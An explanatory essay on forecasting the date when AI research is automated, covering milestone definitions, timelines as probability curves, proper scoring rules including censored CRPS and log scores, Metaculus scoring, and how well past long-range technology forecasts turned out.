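# Forecasting when AI research will be automated, and scoring the forecasters

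## The event being forecast and how a forecast of its date is stated

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers and engineers with little or no human labour. That work includes writing code, running experiments on large computer clusters and deciding which experiments deserve the computing time. OpenAI has set a target date for building such a system. Surveys, forecasting tournaments, statistical models and individual researchers have produced many other dates, from 2027 to the second half of the century. The dates differ partly because forecasters disagree about AI, and partly because they attach their dates to different events or report different summaries of the same forecast.

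### Why the date matters

AI systems that can do AI research can help build better AI systems, which can then do more of the research. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. They disagree about how much it would speed up AI progress, because experiments need computing power as well as labour. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a pilot study called *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), which treated a threefold rise in the pace of AI progress as an event worth forecasting. At that pace, three years of progress would happen in one, and METR thought the effects could spread quickly from AI companies to the rest of the economy.

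The loop could also magnify mistakes. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gives the example of a 99.9% accurate method for keeping AI systems to their designers' intentions. If each generation of AI builds the next and the errors compound, accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and roughly 60% after 500. The date of automation is therefore also a deadline for anyone who wants better safety methods or laws in place.

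### The milestones, from easier to harder

OpenAI's "automated research intern" is the least demanding milestone. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines it as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI announced this goal in the autumn of 2025 and reported in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached the goal.

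The Automated Coder (AC) is a milestone from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) define a company as having an AC when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Such a company could still employ programmers, because humans and AI together may do better than either alone. The technical definition, in the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), allows the AI coders to use no more than 5% of the company's computing power. The group's earlier work used a harder milestone, the "superhuman coder", which matches a company whose coders are all as good as its best one, thirty times faster and thirty times as numerous, so a forecast date for one milestone does not apply to the other.

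OpenAI's next goal is an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) describes it as an AI that handles entire research projects, and Fortune (2026) adds that it could set its own research questions. OpenAI describes a system that works under human supervision. These descriptions do not specify how good the projects must be or how much supervision the system may need.

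*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) as roughly the point when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers without AI. This requires coding ability and what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, the skill of setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results.

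Clark's own milestone is "no-human-involved AI R&D", meaning an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor autonomously. Lists like this one usually place it above SAR, but that order is uncertain because Clark's test is about autonomy rather than quality. A slow, unimaginative system that built a slightly better successor without human help would pass Clark's test but fail the SAR test.

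Artificial general intelligence (AGI) covers most cognitive work, not just AI research, and its definitions vary so much that a forecast date means little without one. The AI Futures Project uses the term only loosely and forecasts the more precisely defined "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group also cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations, a gap of 69 years between events that sound nearly the same.

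AC could come well before SAR. A hypothetical company's researchers might have 500 ideas for improving the next model and enough computing power to test 20 a month. Engineers used to need three weeks to program each test. AI now programs all of them overnight, and the company would rather lose the engineers than the AI, so it has its Automated Coder. But the company can still run only 20 tests a month. If the AI picks poor ones or misreads the results, the computing time is wasted, so the company keeps its human researchers to choose the tests.

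OpenAI's figures from 2026 are consistent with this. Its researchers handed more work of every kind to AI agents between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of what the agents wrote. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Clark doubts that the remaining gap is very deep, because he thinks AI advances mostly by scaling up a system, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so an uncreative AI could still advance the field, but more slowly.

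### A timeline is a curve

A careful forecaster gives a timeline, which is a probability distribution over the date the milestone arrives, rather than a single date. Forecasters usually draw a timeline as a cumulative curve, which shows the probability that the milestone has arrived by each year. The curve never falls, and it levels off below 100% if the milestone might never arrive.

Here is an invented timeline, as someone might state it at the start of 2027.

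| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 15% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 75% |
| 2036–2045 | 15% | 90% |
| 2046–2065 | 10% | 100% |

One person's forecast, made on one day, can be summarized by three different dates. The mode, or most likely single year, is 2028. The median, the date by which the cumulative probability reaches 50%, is in the middle of 2030. The mean, the average of all possible dates weighted by their probability, is in 2034 if the probability is spread evenly within each period.

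The mean, median and mode differ because the curve is skewed to the right. The milestone cannot arrive before today, but it can arrive very late. The mean is the most sensitive to those late dates. Moving the latest 10% of the probability twenty years later adds two years to the mean but does not change the median or the mode. If the forecast gives even a small chance to "never", the mean has no finite value. This is a good reason to publish medians. Real forecasts can be more lopsided than the invented one. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a timeline with a median of mid-2032, a 10% point five years before the median and a 90% point more than fifty years after it.

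People have confused the mode with the median in the best-known forecast in the field. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They explained in a note added in November 2025 that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. *Introducing AI 2027*, the announcement on a co-author's blog, Astral Codex Ten, had already suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which means about a one-in-five chance that events move even faster.

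Early in 2026 several newspapers reported that the forecast had moved later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) replied that The Guardian, The Independent and others had compared two different statistics, the old modal year and the output of a new model with every parameter set to its median. That output can differ a good deal from the median of the model's simulated dates. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, or about two and a half years. Counting from the old modal year makes the delay look about a year longer.

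Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. A survey can ask how likely the milestone is by 2040, or by what year it becomes 50% likely. Both answers describe the same curve of probability over time, so they should agree, but the AI Futures Project notes that the 2023 survey found huge differences between them.

### Deciding whether it has happened

Resolution is the decision, under rules fixed in advance, that a forecast event has or has not happened. This is easy for an election but harder for the automation of AI research. OpenAI set the research-intern goal, measured its own progress and announced its own success. Outside judges have trouble as well. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible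 that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so readers cannot check the judgment.

A loosely worded forecast is hard to score, even when the forecaster isn't hiding anything. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to restate the company's prediction more precisely before events could prove it true or false.

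A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events they call 70% likely occur, and likewise for other probabilities. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts. Automated AI research will arrive at most once, so that event alone can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. This is part of the appeal of superforecasters, people selected for their high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. But their record is on other questions, and it remains to be seen whether their skill carries over to this one.

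### Time horizon and uplift

Many timelines rest on one of two measurements. The first is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the AI on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that predicted chance is 50%; a stricter version uses 80%. The 2025 paper put OpenAI's o3 model at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

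A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, and the AI usually finishes them much faster. An AI with this horizon cannot necessarily do every two-hour job a manager might give it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the test tasks are tidy and self-contained, closer to what a new hire could do in two hours than to the work of someone who knows the project. The error bars are also wide. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under 2 hours to more than 20. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

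Uplift is the factor by which AI raises workers' output. It is easy to confuse with the speed of AI progress as a whole, and a calculation by Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, shows how much the two can differ. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps them with nothing else, the uplift to their research under a standard economic model is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa lowers this to about 2.5 because some of the new code is padded or barely useful.

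Progress also depends on computing power, which AI labour does not supply. Kwa borrows one estimate that, with computing power held fixed, the overall speed-up equals the labour uplift raised to the power 0.55. A labour uplift of 2.8 would then make progress only about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5.

That exponent is disputed. Anthropic's staff reported a median productivity uplift of 4x in a March 2026 survey, and the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a 40x labour speed-up would much more than double progress. An exponent of 0.55 would give more than a sevenfold speed-up, whereas Anthropic's estimate implies an exponent of about 0.19. Forecasters who agree about the staff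 productivity surveys could therefore still disagree about the date if they use different exponents.

### Conditions, and what a date leaves out

Some forecasts are conditional. Lifland and colleagues expect SAR in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 60% chance by some date without a slowdown and 10% with one, and thinks a slowdown is 25% likely. The overall chance is then 0.75 × 60% plus 0.25 × 10%, or 47.5%. Quoting the 60% as an unconditional forecast overstates how likely the forecaster thinks SAR is by that date. If governments or companies slow down, the conditional forecast is void and nobody can score it. The condition also needs its own resolution rule. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after a security incident, and people could reasonably disagree about whether a longer pause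 of that kind would count as "substantial".

Whether AI can ever do research without people is a separate question from when it will, and Kokotajlo treats it as one to settle before building any detailed model. In a timeline, the possibility that it can't is part of the probability left over after the last date. In December 2025, Kokotajlo still gave a 6% chance that there would be no AGI even in 2050.

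The speed of progress after AC is a separate question. Forecasters call this phase takeoff, and often measure it as the time from AC to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, some takeoffs last months, while others stall until more computing power arrives. Early AC dates tend to go with fast takeoffs in the model. Kokotajlo is not sure this is right, because enormous amounts of computing power would accumulate during a long wait, so a late AC could be followed by an extremely fast takeoff.

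## How a forecast of a date is scored

A score measures how far a stated probability was from what happened. Scoring is simplest for yes-or-no questions, and a timeline is in effect a series of these, such as whether the milestone has arrived by the end of 2027 or by the end of 2028. Timelines for automated AI research are hard to score because every answer so far is "no".

### Scoring one probability

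The obvious scoring rule, which gives forecasters the probability they put on whatever happened, rewards them for exaggerating. Under this rule, someone who said 80% scores 0.8 if the event happens and 0.2 if it doesn't. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the scoring guide of a large forecasting website, illustrates the problem with a fair die, which has about a 17% chance of landing on six. Someone who reports 17% scores 0.72 on average, but someone who reports 5% scores 0.80.

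Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist, proposed a better rule in 1950:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and a forecaster who says 50% gets 0.25 either way.

Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p. The score he or she should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

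The last term does not depend on the report. The term (p − q)² is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so an honest report has the best expected score, and any other report makes the expected score worse by (p − q)².

Statisticians call such a rule strictly proper. In the standard definition (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*), a rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if no other report ties with it. The "strictly" is needed because a rule that gives everyone a score of 42 is technically proper, as Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022) point out in *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?*

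The main alternative is the logarithmic score:

Log score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

A forecast of 80% costs 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it doesn't. This rule is strictly proper too. The expected score is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and its slope is zero only at p = q. (Metaculus leaves out the minus sign, so its users want high scores. Here lower is always better, except in Metaculus' own figures.)

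The Brier and log scores differ most near 0% and 100%. If a forecaster moves from 99% to 99.9% and is wrong, the penalty grows by 2.3 under the log score but by only 0.018 under the Brier score. A wrong forecast of 100% gets an infinite penalty under the log score. Metaculus uses log scores because it wants to forecast rare events with large consequences, where the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters. That difference also matters for AI timelines. If AI research were automated next year, the Brier score would barely separate someone who had given that a 1% chance from someone who had given it 0.1%.

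### From one probability to a whole curve

Write F(s) for the forecast probability that the milestone has arrived by date s, and t for the date it really arrives. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is

CRPS = ∫ (F(s) − 1{s ≥ t})² ds

The term 1{s ≥ t} is 0 before the milestone arrives and 1 afterwards. The expression inside the integral is therefore the Brier score for the question "has the milestone arrived by date s?", and the CRPS adds up these Brier scores over every cut-off date. An honest report gives the best expected score at each cut-off, so it also gives the best expected total.

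The CRPS is measured in units of time. If a forecaster is certain of a single date, the CRPS is the number of years by which that date is wrong. Adding up the Brier scores for each year-end gives a coarser version that anyone can calculate by hand.

The log score also extends to dates, as −ln f(t), where t is the true date and f is the forecast's probability density, roughly the probability per unit of time. The score depends only on the density at the true date. According to *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020), the log score is the only smooth proper rule for continuous quantities with this property.

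Suppose the milestone arrives in 2029. One forecaster gave 5% to 2029 and 95% to 2028, and another gave 5% to 2029 and 95% to 2045. Scored on the year of arrival, both get a log score of 3.0. The CRPS, which is the sum of the year-end Brier scores, is 0.9 for the first and 14.4 for the second. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* prefers the log score, on the ground that only the probability given to the actual outcome should count. But for anyone who uses a timeline to plan, being one year out is much better than being sixteen years out, so the CRPS is more useful.

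Many forecasters publish only a few percentiles, such as a median and a 90% point. Quantile loss handles these. If a forecaster gives date x as the point by which the probability reaches α, the loss is

α(t − x) if the milestone arrives after x
(1 − α)(x − t) if it arrives by x

This rule is fair because forecasters minimize their expected loss by answering honestly. Moving x one day later raises the loss by 1 − α of a day if the milestone arrives by x, which has probability F(x), and lowers it by α of a day otherwise. The expected change is F(x) − α, so the forecaster should keep moving x later until F(x) reaches α, which is the honest answer. For a median, the loss is half the error in years.

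Eli Lifland's 10% point, median and 90% point were mid-2027, mid-2032 and some time after mid-2082. If his milestone arrived in mid-2029, the 10% point would add 0.2 to his loss, the median 1.5 and the 90% point more than 5.3. Most of his loss would come from the 90% point, which reflects his doubt that the milestone would arrive this century.

The mode of a curve has no fair score. In their review of the theory in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) note that no scoring function makes the mode of a continuous distribution the best answer. A judge can mark a modal year, such as the 2027 of *AI 2027*, right or wrong, but a miss of one year would get the same mark as a miss of forty. The *AI 2027* authors' full curves are much better to score than their headline year.

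### When the milestone has not arrived

If the milestone has not arrived by the scoring date, the scorer knows only that its date is later. Statisticians call such an outcome censored. Medical researchers face the same problem when patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and most of the theory on handling it comes from their work on survival forecasts.

Scoring only the events that have already happened can favor forecasters who expect events too early. Taggart and colleagues at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology showed this with a simulation. They generated failure times for 10,000 products, with an average of six months, and invented several forecasters. "HighInfoHannah" knows most of what determines each failure time and reports the correct distribution for the rest. "PessimisticPenny" knows the same things but expects the remaining wait to be half as long as it really is on average.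 After four months, about 21% of the products had failed. On those products alone, Penny's average CRPS was 0.237 and Hannah's was 0.315. Lower is better, so Penny outscored Hannah, because only the early failures were counted and her forecasts were too early. In the same way, scoring forecasters only on the AI milestones reached so far will favor anyone who expected everything to come soon.

Another faulty method is the survival-CRPS, which statisticians proposed for medical forecasts. It uses the full CRPS if the event happens before the cut-off, and only the part up to the cut-off if it doesn't. For dates after the cut-off, forecasters are therefore penalized only if the event has already happened, and then for every percentage point by which their forecast falls short of 100%. They score best by claiming that the event is certain to happen by just after the cut-off, whatever they believe.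 With a cut-off at two months, Penny beat Hannah on this score as well, by 0.005 to 0.007.

The remedy is to treat the forecast exactly as the calendar has treated the outcome. All the probability after the cut-off date c goes into one category, "not yet", and the scorer then applies an ordinary proper rule:

CRPS up to c = ∫ (F(s) − 1{s ≥ t})² ds, over dates before c only

Log score up to c = −ln f(t) if the milestone arrived before c, and −ln(1 − F(c)) if it didn't

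The proof takes two steps. If F is the forecaster's true belief, then moving all of F's probability after the cut-off into "not yet" gives the forecaster's true belief about what the scorer will see at the cut-off. A strictly proper rule gives that belief the best expected score. Statisticians call this form of the CRPS the threshold-weighted CRPS, and *Weighted scoringRules* (2023) traces it to work by Matheson and Winkler in 1976 and by Gneiting and Ranjan in 2011. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (Yanagisawa, 2023) gives a rigorous proof for a version of the log score. In the simulation, Hannah ranks first on both scores at cut-offs of six and twelve months.

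The method also works on real forecasts of rare events. Taggart and colleagues compared two systems that predict when an Australian river will reach flood level within the next seven days. In over 81% of the 665 forecast rounds, the river did not even reach the minor flood level in that period. The threshold-weighted CRPS could still separate the two systems, with average scores of 3.29 and 3.74 hours.

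Two timelines that agree up to a cut-off at the end of 2026 get the same score on that date, even if one has a median of 2035 and the other of 2080. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) shows that when two forecasts imply the same probabilities for everything observable, no score based on the observations can separate them. For example, if researchers follow patients for two years, a five-year survival probability is extrapolation.

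The same limit applies to percentiles. A percentile later than the cut-off counts as the cut-off, so with a cut-off at the end of 2030, Lifland's median and his 90% point would both count as "end of 2030". In the simulation, this nearly erased the difference between two forecasters, one of whom had much better information. At six months, their 90% points were both past the cut-off in about 97% of cases, and Taggart and colleagues needed 500,000 cases instead of 10,000 to tell the forecasters apart.

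No proper score exists for a mean date while the outcome is censored, because two forecast curves can agree up to the cut-off and have different means. A curve that gives some probability to "never" can still be scored, because the scorer needs only the part before the cut-off.

All this assumes that the cut-off date has nothing to do with the event. In medical trials, patients leave at different times, and statisticians often correct for that by giving extra weight to the patients they could still observe. Zobolas and colleagues argue that the weighted Brier score can favour forecasts that put the event too early when some patients never have it. But Jonkers and colleagues show that essentially the same score is proper if dropping out is independent of the event and the probabilities of dropping out are known. A timeline with a fixed calendar cut-off needs no weights.

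Forecasts that assume no slowdown are harder to score fairly, because governments are probably more likely to slow AI down when automation looks close. A slowdown would void the forecast in cases where the milestone was about to arrive, so the remaining cases would make late dates look more accurate than they were.

### Two timelines, scored year by year

Forecaster A expects automation soon, and B expects a long wait. The table shows each forecaster's cumulative probability at the end of each year and running total of Brier scores if the milestone arrives during 2029.

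| End of | Arrived? | A's probability | A's total | B's probability | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | No | 5% | 0.003 | 1% | 0.000 |
| 2027 | No | 50% | 0.253 | 4% | 0.002 |
| 2028 | No | 70% | 0.743 | 8% | 0.008 |
| 2029 | Yes | 80% | 0.783 | 12% | 0.783 |
| 2030 | Yes | 85% | 0.805 | 16% | 1.488 |

At the end of 2028, B is far ahead, with a score of 0.008 to A's 0.743 (lower is better). A year later their scores are equal. By the end of 2030, A is ahead, with 0.805 to B's 1.488, and its lead will grow further if B's curve stays low after that.

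The score was working correctly in 2028, because B had given more probability to what had happened up to then. Under a proper score, a forecaster who reports the true probabilities has the best expected total at every cut-off, but the ranking of two forecasters who are wrong in different ways can change between cut-offs. The ranking of the simulated forecasters also changed. One who knew more but always predicted failures too late beat a less informed but unbiased one at six months (0.380 to 0.440) and lost at twelve months (0.943 to 0.920).

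By the end of 2030, A will have the better total if the milestone arrives in 2029 or earlier, and B will otherwise. A would put the chance of A winning at 80%, and B would put it at 12%. Someone who chooses the cut-off after seeing what happened can therefore choose the winner, which is a good reason to fix the cut-off and the spacing of the questions in advance.

The log score gives a similar result in a form that is easier to interpret. At the end of 2028, A had given 30% to "not yet" and B had given it 92%, so their log scores are 1.20 and 0.08. The gap between two log scores measures the strength of the evidence. Here the evidence favours B by about 3 to 1, so a reader who had trusted the two curves equally should now give B's about a 75% chance of being the better one. If the milestone then arrives in 2029, the reader should compare the 10% that A gave to that year with the 4% that B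 gave to it. The evidence now favours A by 2.5 to 1, and the chance that A's curve is the better one rises to about 71%.

### Why one event cannot establish skill

Odds of 2.5 to 1 are real evidence about which curve is better, but only weak evidence about which person is the better forecaster. Someone who is good at forecasting AI should be right across many questions, and the table contains only one, because a single date settles all five rows. The rows have only six possible sets of answers, one for each year in which the milestone could arrive and one for "later", whereas five independent yes-or-no questions would have 32. If A's forecast is too early in the 2027 row, it is very likely to be too early in the 2028 row as well, so the second error adds little information about A's judgment.

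How many independent questions would be enough? Suppose that a series of events each has a true probability of 70%. One forecaster correctly says 70% every time and another says 60%. When an event happens, their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.16, so the better forecaster gains 0.07. When it doesn't, the scores are 0.49 and 0.36, and the better forecaster loses 0.13. The average gain per question is

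0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01

The gain on each question is either +0.07 or −0.13. These values are 0.2 apart, so the standard deviation is 0.2 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.092. After n questions, the standard error of the average gain is 0.092/√n. The average gain of 0.01 equals two standard errors when √n is about 18.3, so n is about 340.

With 340 questions, the expected gap is two standard errors, so the measured gap would be smaller than that about half the time by chance. An 80% chance of measuring a gap of at least two standard errors takes roughly 680 questions. The number of questions needed is proportional to the inverse square of the difference, so telling 70% from 65% takes four times as many as telling 70% from 60%.

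Nikos Bosse got similar results from simulated tournaments in *comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* (2023). He gave one forecaster the true probabilities and added random noise to the others' forecasts. With 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a standard statistical test detected the difference less than half the time. In a 50-question tournament, the noisiest forecaster beat the perfect one about 8% of the time, and one with half as much noise did so about 24% of the time.

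Unlike Bosse's questions, questions about AI progress over the same few years aren't independent, because they share causes such as chip supply, investment and the success of a few training methods. If the gains on any two questions have a correlation of just 0.1, a standard formula for the effective sample size is n/(1 + 0.1(n − 1)), so 340 questions are equivalent to about ten independent ones. Adding more such questions hardly helps, since the effective number can never exceed ten.

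Only questions from different fields or different periods avoid this problem, and they measure a more general skill. Some researchers instead score forecasters on nearer-term AI questions, or on how well they predict one another's answers. These methods give results sooner, but it is unclear how well those results predict accuracy about the distant date.

### Skill compared with a baseline

A Brier score of 0.1 may be excellent or terrible, depending on how hard the question was. Forecasters therefore compare it with the score of some simple method that needs no insight:

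Skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline's score)

A skill score of 100% means the forecast is perfect, 0% means it is no better than the baseline, and a negative score means it is worse. Weather forecasters, for example, use the historical frequency of rain on a given date as the baseline.

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote 1,499 questions about the news, and about 29% of the events happened. A forecaster who answered 29% every time would have scored about 0.207. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134, a skill of about 35%.

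Calibration alone isn't enough. Someone who answered 29% to every one of these questions would be perfectly calibrated but would give no information about which events were more likely. Bosse and colleagues split each Brier score into a calibration error, a term that rewards separating the events that happen from those that don't, and a term that depends only on the base rate. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini was slightly better calibrated than the larger GPT-5 but worse at separating events, and its overall score was worse, at 0.155 against 0.149.

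AI research has never been automated, so there is no historical frequency to use as a baseline. Any baseline is therefore somewhat arbitrary, and the choice can determine who appears to have skill. The table below scores several candidate baselines on the same year-end questions as A and B.

| Forecast | Total to end of 2028, no arrival | Total to end of 2030, arrival in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.743 | 0.805 |
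| B | 0.008 | 1.488 |
| 50% at every date | 0.750 | 1.250 |
| "Not yet" at every date | 0 | 2.000 |
| Equal chance in each year 2026–2045 | 0.035 | 1.238 |
| Equal chance in each year 2026–2125 | 0.001 | 1.826 |
| Rule of succession from 1956 | 0.003 | 1.772 |
| Rule of succession from 2012 | 0.046 | 1.231 |

The last two rows use a formula by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which gives a 1/(n + 2) chance of success on the next try after n failures in a row. Each year counts as a try, but the formula doesn't determine which year to start from. If the count starts in 1956, when AI got its name at a Dartmouth College workshop, the chance for 2026 is 1 in 72 and the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 is 7%. If it starts in 2012, when neural networks had their breakthrough in image recognition, those chances are 1 in 16 and 25%.

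At the end of 2028, B's skill is 77% against a baseline that spreads the probability evenly over twenty years, but about minus 480% against one that spreads it over a hundred years. No one can beat the "not yet" baseline until the milestone arrives, so it is useless for judging forecasters before then. Almost everyone looks good against a flat 50%, but A barely beats it because A scored so badly in the early years.

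No baseline in the table should be the official one. Beating several reasonable baselines is stronger evidence of a forecaster's skill than beating a single one picked afterwards. The most demanding baseline is usually what other informed people were predicting at the time.

### How Metaculus scores date questions

A date question on Metaculus has a range, such as 2026 to 2050, and forecasters spread their probability across it and beyond its ends. If the event happens within the range, Metaculus applies the log score to the forecaster's density at that date. It first adds a small uniform amount to every forecaster's density so that nobody gets an infinitely bad score. If the date is after the end of the range, Metaculus scores the probability the forecaster put there, as it would for a yes-or-no question. This is the censored log score described above, with the end of the range as the cut-off.

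Metaculus reports the result as two scores, and higher is better on both. The Baseline score compares the forecast with a flat curve over the range, and on date questions it can run from −230 to +183. Metaculus concedes that the flat curve is easy to beat. The question writer also sets the baseline, perhaps unintentionally, by choosing where the range ends.

The Peer score compares a forecast with everyone else's on the same question. The Peer scores on a question add up to zero, so an easy question can't raise everyone's score. But the score depends on how good the other forecasters are, so a good Peer score on one AI question may mean only that the others were less accurate.

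Forecasters can change their forecasts while a question is open, so Metaculus averages each person's score over the time until the scheduled closing date. If the event happens early, the remaining time counts as zero. Without this rule, people could cheat on questions where an early answer can only be "yes", such as "will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" They could forecast nearly 100% at first and lower the figure towards the end. If the landing came early, the high forecast would make up most of their average. If it never came, the later, lower forecasts would reduce their loss.

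The rule keeps the score proper, but the reward for correctly forecasting an early date looks oddly small. Suppose a yes-or-no question asks whether AI research will be automated by the end of 2039. It opens at the start of 2026 and resolves "yes" at the end of 2028. A forecaster who said 80% throughout has a Baseline score of +68 for those three years and zero for the other eleven, so the average is about +15. Someone who said 20% throughout averages about −28. If the milestone had not arrived by the end of 2039, the forecaster who said 80% would have received the full −132.

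In its tournaments, Metaculus also gives less weight to questions that are highly correlated with others, so that one lucky guess about a shared cause doesn't count many times. It adds up each person's weighted Peer scores and divides the prize money in proportion to the square of the total. Metaculus describes this method as essentially proper when a tournament has enough independent questions. A tournament of yearly questions about one AI milestone would not meet that condition.

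## How old long-range technology forecasts turned out

Researchers have checked several large collections of old forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. They judged between 14% and 76% of the forecasts to be right, depending on the collection and on what they counted as right. Most of the forecasters gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or a CRPS for their forecasts. The collections still help people forecasting automated AI research judge whether forecasters tend to name dates that are too early or too late, and how wide a range of dates should be.

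### Counting hits

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts grade the list. The experts worked independently and used a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?", according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016). A forecast passed if its average grade was at least "a good prediction of innovation that has materialized".

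About 45% of the forecasts passed, with about 80% passing in computing and communications and below about 50% in the other fields. The experts gave their best grades to cheap worldwide communication, the use of computers throughout business, satellite broadcasts to homes and the many uses of lasers. They gave their worst grades to human hibernation (which was on the list twice), nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and cheap missile defence.

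Kahn and Wiener were overconfident. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for the "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. Muehlhauser thinks they meant that 90–95 of the 100 would happen. A second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" innovations, supports this reading. They gave these innovations odds equivalent to probabilities of 17% to 83%, so they must have put the first 100 above 83%. If they gave each of the 100 a 90% chance and 45 came true, their average Brier score was 0.45. Saying 50% every time would have scored a better 0.25. Even if "great likelihood" meant only 65%, they would have scored 0.29.

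Forecasts of military technology had the highest hit rate. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, took 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the forecasts, giving partial credit to those that were half right, and the average grade was 0.76. Accuracy differed greatly between information technologies and technologies with physical effects, so this average may not apply to any one field.

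The test was also fairly easy to pass. A technology counted if anyone in the world had fully tested a working system, offered one for sale or started using one experimentally, even if no army had adopted it. An automated AI researcher could pass a test like this long before it met the definition of SAR, which requires that a company would rather rely on AI than on the best human researchers.

Nearly all these forecasts are predictions that something will happen, so someone who expected every advance to happen could score well in a fast-moving field. Kott and Perconti describe one study that avoids this problem. In 1981 researchers wrote 18 scenarios for mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions were right. Someone guessing by coin toss would do at least that well about 5% of the time.

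The table also includes two studies that tested whether events happened close to their forecast dates.

| Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 innovations in *The Year 2000* | 33 | Judges' average grade of "good" or better | about 45% |
| 81 military technologies | 20–30 | A working system exists somewhere, with partial credit | 76% |
| 18 scenarios for mental health care | 30 | Happened or didn't, as predicted | 72% |
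| Technology forecasts checked in 2013 | 11 or more | Happened within 30% of the forecast period | 14% |
| 435 forecasts on many subjects, checked in 2018 | 10 or more | Same 30% rule | 35% |

### Too early or too late?

Carie Mullins, a co-author of the 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, led the larger follow-up, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). It extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000 and could check 435 of them. Under the 30% rule, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 counts as right if the event happens between 1997 and 2003.

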